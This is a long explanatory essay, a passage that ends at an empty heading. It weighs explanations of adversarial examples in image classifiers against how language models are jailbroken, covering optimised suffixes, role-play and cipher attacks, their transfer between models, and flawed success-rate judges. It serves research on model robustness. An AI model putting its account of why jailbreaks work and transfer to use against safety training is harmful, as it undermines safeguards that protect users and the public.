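# Which explanation of adversarial examples best predicts how language models are jailbroken

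## Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and what an explanation has to predict

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong when a person would not. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which studied image classifiers, neural networks that take in the pixels of a picture and return a label. They found that, for every network and every picture they tried, they could compute a change too faint to notice that made the network mislabel the picture.

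*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case. A network labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Adding a faint pattern computed from the network itself changed the label to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. The pattern shifted each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The direction of such a change matters far more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly, but adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. People are far less vulnerable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an attacker can reduce a classifier that beats humans at a task to the level of guessing,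 though people under time pressure also seem to be fooled by some altered inputs.

Language models can fail in a related way when given a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), which teaches it to continue almost any kind of writing, including dangerous instructions. They then train it on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, to be helpful and to decline certain requests. Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches refusal.

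### Two kinds of jailbreak

Some jailbreaks use an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that makes the model answer a harmful request when appended to it. A computer program searches for the suffix, which usually looks like gibberish, and a reader can't tell why it works. Other jailbreaks use meaningful text. The attacker asks the model to play a character without scruples, sets the request inside a story, argues for it, or puts it into a cipher or a language that few people speak.

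In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Anwar, Saparov and colleagues divide readable attacks further. They call role-play and persuasion "model psychology" attacks. They think encodings and rare languages work because safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, so a model can understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. They leave open whether readable and unreadable attacks act on the same mechanisms inside the model, and whether hardening a model against one kind helps against the other.

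The line between automated and hand-written jailbreaks is a little blurred, since attackers also use language models to search automatically for persuasive wordings, but it matters a good deal for choosing between explanations. An explanation of why tiny numerical changes alter a network's output may fit suffixes well but fail to account for role-play. One based on gaps in safety training covers ciphers naturally, but it does not obviously explain why one meaningless string works when many others do not.

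### Where the comparison with images is weak

Attacks on image classifiers come with a size limit. A typical rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, which is too little to change what the image shows. The true label stays the same, so any change in the network's answer is an error. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why jailbreaks have no similar limit in *Position*, a paper arguing that research on attacks has become harder to do well since it turned to language models. An image attack needs a limit because otherwise the attacker could replace a cat with a dog, and the answer "dog" would be correct. A language model should never give the harmful answer, whatever the prompt, so there is no original input to stay close to and no agreed limit on the attacker's changes. Without a limit, trivial cases also count as jailbreaks. For example, asking a model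 to repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied produces harmful text but reveals no new weakness.

Text is also discrete. A pixel can be made very slightly brighter, but the smallest possible edit to a prompt swaps one token for another. Methods that follow gradients toward the worst input work very well on images and poorly on text. Rando and colleagues describe the search over text as close to random, and they report that human attackers still beat automated ones at finding the worst prompts. But several studies cited by Anwar and colleagues find that when a language model also accepts images, attacks through the image are easy and effective. This suggests that searching over text is difficult more because text is discrete than because of anything special about language models.

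How far the analogy holds depends on the kind of jailbreak. A suffix leaves the wording of the request unchanged. A person would ignore the gibberish and judge the request as before, so the "true label", which is that the model ought to refuse, stays the same. This is close to the panda example. With a role-play prompt, the label itself may be disputed, since reasonable people differ about what a novelist may ask. The model may also correctly identify the request as harmful and still comply, whereas the classifier that answers "gibbon" has misidentified the image. An explanation of the classifier's mistake therefore does not necessarily explain why the model complies.

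### Representations and directions

Several of the accounts concern what happens inside the network, and a simple geometrical picture is enough to follow them. A network processes its input in layers, each made of many units, and each unit computes a number called its activation. The list of activations at one layer is the model's representation of the input at that layer. If a layer had only two units, each input would be represented there by a point on a plane.

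Suppose a model has two units, and an arrow of length one, (0.6, 0.8), in the plane of their activations represents the feature "this text is in French". To measure how strongly an input has the feature, we multiply its activations by the arrow's coordinates and add the results. An input at (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. An input at (4, −3) scores 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the model does not detect French in it, even though its first unit is more active than the first input's. Moving the first input one step along the arrow raises its score to 6, while moving it one step at right angles to the arrow leaves the score at 5. An attacker who wants to change what the model detects therefore has to find the right direction, because a short step along it changes the score more than a long step at right angles to it.

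Real layers have thousands of units, but early evidence for the picture came from small networks. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, then those that scored highest along a randomly chosen direction, and found that the images in each set shared recognisable visual themes. They concluded that meaning is held in the space as a whole, not in individual units. One later account of adversarial examples starts from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Another starts from the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average representations of harmful and harmless requests.

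### How researchers judge success

Nearly all the evidence about jailbreaks consists of attack success rates, which require a judge to decide which responses count as successes. Human experts are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use automatic judges. Early studies searched each response for stock refusal phrases and counted it as a success if they found none. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses this method as its primary measure, applying a list of 30 phrases to about 215,000 responses, with a language model as a second judge.

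The trouble is that a response can avoid refusing without helping. It can be incoherent, repeat the question, or wander off the subject. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If an attack truly succeeds at a rate α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)),

where the true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it accepts as well. Take an attack that really works on 5% of requests, and a judge that catches every success but passes half of the failures. The measured rate is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 52.5%. The weaker the attack, the more failures there are to miscount, and the greater the inflation.

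*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect is in practice. The study ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways: by refusal phrases, by a classifier trained on human preferences, and by a language model that used a written rubric to judge whether the answer was specific and convincing. The rates below are averages across the three models.

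| Prompt | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a rare language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fixed science-fiction template | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Optimised suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation goes from the best of the eight attacks to the worst. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses selected for one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The table can't be used to rank the attacks, because they had different numbers of tries and nobody has checked this particular rubric judge against human labels. It does show how much a reported success rate can depend on the judge. A judge can also undercount successes, as the trained classifier seems to have done when it gave the science-fiction template none.

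Giving a judge harmless questions is a good way to expose its faults, because there is no attack to succeed. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports this check on four models. The study's own judge labelled between 61% and 70% of the harmless prompts as successful jailbreaks, and on the harmful prompts its success rate was within one percentage point of the share of non-refusals. The paper rejects every attack success rate the judge produced.

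Human ratings support the same conclusion. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had five people rate how far each of 1,361 responses was a real jailbreak, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Matching refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.484 higher than the human ones on average, and its ranking of the attacks correlated negatively with the human ranking. Their own rubric, which gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the answer is, gave scores that were 0.012 higher. One reason for the gap is that many jailbreaks seem to make models more compliant but less capable. When the researchers tested a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, the attacks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to make its answers worse.

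Newer judges do better but still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best judge, which breaks a request into sub-questions and scores each, wrongly counted 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other, though its designers had also built one of those sets. A judge that gives a single overall verdict did much worse on the harder set, where human labellers agreed with only 64.7% of its success verdicts.

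### Three facts to predict, and a standard

The first fact to predict is transfer, which means that an attack made for one model often works on another. Szegedy and colleagues saw this in images from the start. Changes computed against one digit-reading network caused a second, smaller network to misread 20.3% of the digits, while larger random noise caused it no errors. Transfer is unsurprising for role-play jailbreaks, which aren't fitted to a particular model, but much less expected for suffixes that are. Anwar and colleagues call the transfer of these suffixes widely observed and list the reason for it as an open question.

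An attack is universal if it works unchanged on many inputs. For images, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports a single faint pattern that misleads a network on most natural photographs. The science-fiction template in the table is a modest example for language models, succeeding in 56 of 150 pairings of request and model under the rubric. Translation would look far more universal, at 144 of 150, if success were judged by refusal phrases, but that measure is unreliable.

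The remaining fact to explain is scaling, or how success changes with model size and attacker effort. Some of the increase with effort follows from probability alone. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Every explanation is compatible with this increase, so it favors none of them. Scaling supports an explanation only if the explanation predicts how p depends on the model, or why the measured curve should differ from this formula, as it will when some requests are harder than others.

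An explanation that fits every possible result explains none of them, so a useful account of adversarial examples has to predict that some results won't occur. One early suspicion, that adversarial examples came from overfitting, made such a prediction, and it turned out to be wrong. Overfitting is a network's habit of memorising accidents of its particular training data. If it were the whole cause, two networks trained on separate data should have separate weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues split a training set into two halves with no image in common, trained networks on each, and found that a relatively large share of the adversarial examples made for one network also fooled networks trained on the other half.

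An explanation gets more credit for predicting a result than for fitting one already known, because someone who knows the result can adjust the theory to match. Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer in 2014, a year after it had been made public, so their explanation gets only some credit for fitting it. They also predicted that if networks behave almost linearly, a crude, quickly computed perturbation that treats them as linear should fool them. That prediction could have failed, but it held. The older accounts of image classifiers were written before there were chatbots to jailbreak, so whatever they imply about jailbreaks counts as prediction, provided that it does follow from the accounts and that nobody filled in missing steps after seeing the results.

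## The account from high dimension and near-linear behaviour

The oldest account explains adversarial examples geometrically. An image is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

Szegedy and colleagues first suggested a different picture, in which misclassified points lie in small "pockets". These are so rare that random sampling almost never hits one, yet so densely spread that one lies near almost every image, much as a rational number lies near every real number. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of one image network could magnify a change. The limits for its eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product, almost 800,000, is an upper limit for the whole network. A high limit doesn't prove that harmful changes exist, although a low one would have ruled them out.

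### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that no pockets are needed, because even a purely linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products, and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most e. Raising a value by e changes the total by e times its weight. To lift the total as far as possible, the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the same way:

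shift = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = e × m × d,

where d is the number of input values and m is the mean absolute weight.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and each value changes by e = 8/255 with the same sign as its weight, the total shifts by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96, though each value contributes only about 0.0003 on average. Random noise of the same size shifts the total much less because most of its changes cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, noise with random signs typically shifts it by e × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The matched change is about 55 times as effective, which is why a network can tolerate heavy noise and still fail on a faint pattern.

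The shift grows in proportion to d only if the weights stay the same size as d increases. If they shrink like 1/√d, the shift grows like √d, and if they shrink like 1/d, it doesn't grow. Even a linear model's vulnerability therefore depends on more than its input dimension.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues applied a crude linear perturbation to handwritten digits, letting each pixel change by up to a quarter of its range. The error rate was 89.4% in a deep network and 99.9% in a linear classifier. When they changed a digit further in the same direction, the deep network's scores changed in nearly straight segments and the wrong label persisted over a wide range.

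The split-data experiment by Szegedy and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the errors lie in small pockets. Changes computed for one network made a network trained on the other half of the data misread 5.9% of test digits. Increasing the average size of those changes from 0.062 to 0.1 per pixel, in the same direction, raised the error rate to 43%, while random noise of that size produced an error rate of 2.7%. If the errors lay in small pockets, the larger changes would usually have moved the images out of them.

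The linear explanation would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Any sufficiently large change that points even partly along the harmful direction will work, so two models with roughly similar weights will share many adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on that task. To check, they gave a deep network's adversarial digits to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near certain learned points. Among digits that both the deep network and the second model misread, the linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the radial network did so 54.3% of the time. Linearity seems to account for much of the agreement, though they acknowledge that it doesn't explain all of it.

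### Shared directions

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) derives how many different directions should work on one input if the model is linear near that input. If the attacker's size limit is k times the smallest change that works, up to k² directions, all at right angles to one another, each work alone. Each needs only 1/k of its length to lie along the best direction, and the squares of these fractions can sum to at most 1. A limit five times the minimum therefore allows 25 directions.

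They then counted such directions in digit classifiers. For two simple networks, they found an average of 44 directions per digit that fooled the first, 25 of which also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the first network's directions fooled the second 89% of the time. Convolutional networks, which are usually used for images, shared far fewer directions. An average of 15 fooled the first network, and about 2 of those also fooled the second.

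The two models' boundaries, the surfaces where the label changes, were also close together. Along an adversarial direction, a typical digit was 1.64 from the first network's boundary, and the two networks' boundaries were on average 0.32 apart. Training the second network adversarially widened this gap to 0.63. Even with the wider gap, an attack of length 5 would go past both boundaries.

Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which adversarial examples don't transfer between models. They took images of 3s and 7s and gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear model can't use this difference, because neither pixel is informative alone, but a model that multiplies pairs of pixels can. Both models remained easy to attack, but neither one's adversarial examples fooled the other. Before the change, more than 60% had transferred. Geometry guarantees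 that each model has directions in which it is easy to attack, but models share those directions only if they also rely on similar patterns in the data.

For a two-class linear classifier, the harmful direction depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* examined how closely this holds for six deep image networks. A single pattern that shifted pixel values by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255 changed the label of 78% to 94% of new photographs, depending on the network. Patterns made for one network changed 39% to 74% of labels on another.

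The paper attributes this to the orientation of the boundary. For most photographs, the shortest change that reached the boundary lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random combination of the top 100 directions, in a space of about 150,000 dimensions, changed 38% of labels on new photographs, whereas a random change of the same length changed 10%. The computed universal pattern of that length changed 85%. Deep networks therefore resemble linear ones in that their weak directions at different inputs are strongly correlated, although deep networks have many such directions and a two-class linear model has only one.

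### Concentration of measure

Another explanation relies only on the geometry of the input space, not on how networks compute. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell which of two nested spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, but an attack that moved points only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

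This happens because most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies very close to any equator one cares to draw. In d dimensions, a random point on a sphere of radius 1 typically sits only about 1/√d above or below it, which is 0.045 when d is 500. Suppose a model errs on 1% of the sphere. The arrangement that keeps the errors farthest from everything else is a cap around one pole, but a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches down to a height of just 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10. In general, if a model's error rate is μ, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

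Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d,

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. To double the distance from 0.10 to 0.21, the model would have to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 to less than 2 in a million. The limit applies to any model, and networks of three quite different designs came close to it.

The result holds only if the classifier makes some errors. Gilmer and colleagues found that one simple network, given unlimited data, learned the task perfectly and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that gives a nearly perfect, robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

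Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for inputs whose values lie between 0 and 1, as pixel values do. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space. A random member of that class is either misclassified already or lies within distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

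where U is the highest density the class reaches, compared with data spread evenly over the whole space. If U is 100 and ε is 1, the probability is at least 97%. In a space of 3,072 dimensions that is a short distance, since opposite corners are 55 apart.

The theorem's guarantee depends on U, however. Suppose that in one class of images every one of the 3,072 values stayed within half of its range. The class would fill at most 1/2^3,072 of the space, U would be at least 2^3,072, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for changes shorter than about 18. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a length of only 1.7. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than its dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability.

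### The law of robustness

None of this yet says what happens as models grow. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect vulnerability to model size through the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a model can magnify a change in its input. A small L means a smooth model that no tiny change can fool. They prove that a model that fits noisy training data more closely than the noise warrants must have

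L ≥ roughly √(nd/p),

where n is the number of training examples, d their dimension, and p the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.

The proof starts with the probability that one fixed model matches n random labels. In many dimensions, a smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all inputs, so it can't easily output 1 for half of the examples and −1 for the rest. This makes the probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family of models with p parameters contains roughly e^p distinguishable members, ignoring logarithmic factors, so p must be at least about nd/L² for a fair chance that at least one matches. Rearranging gives the bound. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, although about n are enough if the fit doesn't have to be smooth.

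Bubeck and Sellke applied the formula to real data, but stressed that the exercise was speculative. For handwritten digits, they guessed an effective dimension of 15 to 150, well below the 784 pixels in each image, which meant a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to 3 million. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion.

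The theorem assumes that smooth functions of the data concentrate around their average, a property called isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives versions that drop two of the original assumptions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and data in which each example depends on the one before. Both extensions bring the law a little closer to language models.

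The bound is still difficult to apply to language models. It limits how smooth a model can be, but training may produce one that is much less smooth. Also, developers usually train larger models on more text, and if n grows in proportion to p, n/p stays the same and the bound doesn't improve. The bound may not apply at all to a model that sees most of its training text only once, since such a model might never fit the noise in that text.

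### Attacks on a language model's activations

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) directly tested the role of dimension in language models. A language model first turns each token into a vector of activations. Fort altered the vectors of the first few tokens and measured the longest randomly chosen continuation that this could make the model produce, token for token, at least half of the time. This length grew in proportion to the number of altered vectors. Each altered vector controlled about 24 tokens of output in a model with 70 million parameters and 128 in one with 1.4 billion.

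Fort's explanation compares the bits an attacker controls in the input with the bits of output. A vector in the smaller model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so choosing 24.2 tokens takes 378 bits. The attacker therefore needs 8,192/378, or about 21.7, bits of input for each bit of output. This ratio stayed between 15 and 25 in five models of one family, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But Phi-1, a Microsoft model with vectors as long as those of the family's 1.4-billion-parameter model, needed 49 bits where that model needed 16, so something other than dimension evidently accounts for the threefold difference.

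The changes had no size limit, so the experiment supports the argument from counting dimensions but doesn't test near-linearity, which concerns small changes. Some of the pattern would hold for any model, because an attacker can't select among more outputs than there are inputs. The theory also predicts that the exchange rate should stay roughly constant as models grow, and it did within that family.

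### Objections and replies

Real data don't lie on a sphere or fill the space evenly, and Gilmer and colleagues found evidence against extending their sphere theorem to such data. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the data, yet the average distance from the data to the region was 6.59. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore appears to allow much more robustness than networks achieve, and adversarial training improves robustness without lowering the ordinary error rate. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also says that the sphere theorem probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

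One reply is that sparse data make classifiers more vulnerable. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) points out that if images lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, many directions lead off the surface. A classifier can label the surface correctly and still be wrong just beside it, where it saw no data. That can't be the whole explanation, since the attack on the nested spheres found errors without leaving the data surface. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) focuses more on the model than the data, and reports that robustness is correlated with the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a concept. Training can reduce that dimension, whereas it can't change the number of pixels.

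*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds experimentally that adversarial examples consistently become easier to construct as input dimension rises. It does not establish whether the cause is the geometry of the data (the concentration-of-measure explanation) or the design of the networks (the linear explanation).

Text is discrete, which is a separate problem, but Fort argues that this only reduces the attacker's control and does not eliminate it. An attacker controls 15.6 bits by choosing a token and 8,192 by altering a vector, so replacing tokens should be about 500 times weaker. In the 70-million-parameter model it was about 200 times weaker, and it took roughly eight replaced tokens to determine one token of output. The prediction is fairly close for such a crude theory. A jailbreak also requires less than an exact continuation,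 since many different answers would count as compliance.

Geometry doesn't show which directions are weak. Most of the mathematics omits this objection, which I find the hardest to answer on the account's own terms.

A linear model's weak directions follow from its weights, but the account doesn't explain why training produced those weights or why networks should share a hundred directions out of 150,000. Later accounts propose explanations, and one of them treats interference between overlapping features as a refinement of linearity.

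### What the account predicts for jailbreaks

The account predicts that a suffix will transfer to a second model to the extent that the two models respond to text in similar, nearly linear ways. Suffixes that push a model well past the point of compliance should transfer better than those that barely succeed, just as lengthened changes to images of digits did. Models that rely on different patterns should share few suffixes, even if each is easy to attack directly. The account explains little about role-play, because it gives no reason why a story should work better than other text of the same length.

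The same suffix should work on many requests if the boundary between refusing and complying is nearly flat, because the same push then works from most starting points. A jailbreak also has to move requests in only one direction, from refusal to compliance. Fort found, however, that when one change had to force different continuations from several contexts at once, the length it could control in each fell in proportion to the number of contexts. A universal suffix should therefore be weaker on each request than one made for that request, unless all the requests need much the same push.

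The account's clearest prediction about scaling is that an attacker's control should grow with the number of tokens they can choose. It predicts nothing about the number of attempts beyond what ordinary probability does. Its predictions about model size diverge. The law of robustness allows larger models to be more robust if the amount of training data stays fixed. Fort's theory makes wider models easier to control through their activations, but width cancels out for attacks through text. An attacker's token carries as many bits as an output token requires, so the control it gives depends only on the exchange rate between input and output bits. If that rate is constant, model size should make no difference to these attacks.

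## The account from predictive but brittle patterns in the data

Geometry explains how tiny changes to an input can add up, but not why a trained network is sensitive to changes in particular directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that those directions carry real information about the label. For example, ears and whiskers help distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, but so do faint patterns that people don't notice. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor the differences people can see. On this account, an attacker changes the network's prediction by altering faint patterns that are useful for classifying ordinary photographs.

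### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions apply to a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label y:

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make to each input:

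average of the lowest reachable y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Suppose two features both have an average correlation of 0.5 with the label. An attacker can lower the first by at most 0.2, to 0.3, so it still points to the right class, but can lower the second by 0.8, to −0.3, so it points to the wrong one. Ordinary training treats the two alike because they predict the label equally well when there is no attack.

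Ilyas and colleagues also analyse classes that form two bell-shaped clouds of points, which shows where harmful weights can come from. In a simple example, each image has only two measurements, brightness and texture, which vary independently. Brightness averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Texture averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Brightness alone identifies the class 84% of the time. Texture alone identifies it 98% of the time because, although it differs less between the classes, it is much more consistent within each one.

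The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its class average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for brightness and 40 for texture. It is right about 99% of the time. An average member of the positive class scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering its texture by 0.2 brings the score to 1 − 4 = −3 and changes the label. An attacker who could change only brightness would have to lower it by more than 5. The classifier is easy to attack because it has learned the data well. Adversarial training would reduce the weight on texture and make the classifier somewhat less accurate.

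### The relabelled-image experiment

To show that real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They slightly altered each training image so that the network assigned it to a chosen target class, then gave the image that class as its label. An image that still plainly showed a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on only these altered images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

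The researchers made two versions of the training set. In one, they picked each target class at random, so what a person sees in a picture is almost no help in predicting its label. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so all the dogs, for instance, would get the same wrong label. They repeated both on a nine-class selection from ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet selection |
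|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned from visible shapes would mislabel every real dog. The new network still classified 43.7% of real CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. It can only have learned to do this from the alterations.

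Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* why this counts against treating adversarial examples purely as bugs. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the original network, the new network would have learned those quirks, which would not have helped it recognise real dogs. Because it did recognise them, at least some of the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

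### Shared patterns and shared attacks

On this account, attacks transfer because two networks trained on similar data tend to learn many of the same brittle patterns, and reversing those patterns should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures made with one original network. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from these pictures. Five designs is a small sample, and similarity to the original network might raise both measures for some other reason, but the account could have failed this test.

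Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, argued against the account and tested it more strongly. Nakkiran looked for alterations that fooled one network while ten others still gave the right answer. These fooled their target 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples fooled the new network 82.5% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, shifting every label to the next class. A network trained on the ordinary adversarial examples gave the true label to 33.2% of real photographs. A network trained on the examples designed to fool only one network gave the true label to 2.8% and the next class's label to 70.8%, because it had learned from the visible content rather than the alterations.

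Nakkiran also built a task without any brittle patterns, in which every picture is nearly all black or nearly all white and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training pictures, including the wrong labels, but a change of 0.01 per pixel then changed its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping the training early gave a robust network. This result resembles Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, in which fitting noise forces a model to magnify small changes.

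Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's examples support their explanation of transfer, since a new network trained on the ones that didn't transfer also learned nothing about the real classes. I think the reply is right, but it means the account explains less. Brittle patterns in the data may explain attacks that transfer, but attacks that work on only one network need another cause.

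### Leakage, copying and entanglement

The alterations might also have added robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures. With random targets it scored 23.5% on real photographs, so visible patterns explain part of that result. With the fixed rule it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% in the table therefore looks like the better evidence for brittle features, though it is the lower figure.

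*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment by Eric Wallace, suggests that the new network may only be copying the original one through its labels. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one can't be copying weights. It could be copying features, but that is what they themselves hypothesize. A later account starts from the same experiment and attributes the brittle features to overlap inside the network.

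Language models show a related effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preferences from seemingly unrelated data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small models a preference for a particular animal, had them generate sequences of numbers, and trained other models on the numbers. When the two models came from the same base model, 97% of the trained models in one family favored the animal more than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the base models differed in starting weights and order of training data, 19% did so, typically by 0.8 points. These results show that meaningless-looking data can carry a signal between models, and that much of the signal may depend on features peculiar to one model, though the experiment did not test attacks.

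*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), examines what the brittle features respond to. They rebuilt test pictures to keep only the features an adversarially trained network uses. A network that had learned only brittle features should have scored at chance on these pictures, but it scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10. In a stricter version, where visible shapes counted against the right answer, it scored 11% to 14%, barely above chance, but 22% to 24% on ImageNet pictures. Springer and colleagues conclude that some brittle features respond to small parts of visible features, such as the texture of a dog's nose.

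They also found that attacks transfer better from slightly robust networks than from ordinary ones. The gain was small when any wrong label counted as a success. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, ordinary networks were nearly useless as sources, and networks trained to resist changes of length 1/16 were far better. Making the source much more robust reduced transfer again. Slightly robust sources would have little reason to do better if every network learned the same brittle patterns. Ordinary networks apparently learn different selections of these patterns, and the ones they share are slightly sturdier.

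Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a real feature should help with more than one kind of learning. They trained networks on pictures containing only robust or only brittle features, using one method with labels and three without, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They tested how accurately a simple classifier could sort real CIFAR-10 photographs using what each network had learned. Under the worst of the four methods, robust features gave 79% of the accuracy that ordinary pictures gave, and brittle features gave 31%. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when they shared a design.

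Li and colleagues therefore call brittle features shortcuts specific to a learning method. This fits the original definition, which only requires a feature to predict the label, and Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed that some models might not learn such features. But it also shows that two models trained on the same data share attacks only if they learn from it in a similar way. Most language models do, because they start by predicting the next token.

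### What a brittle pattern would be in text

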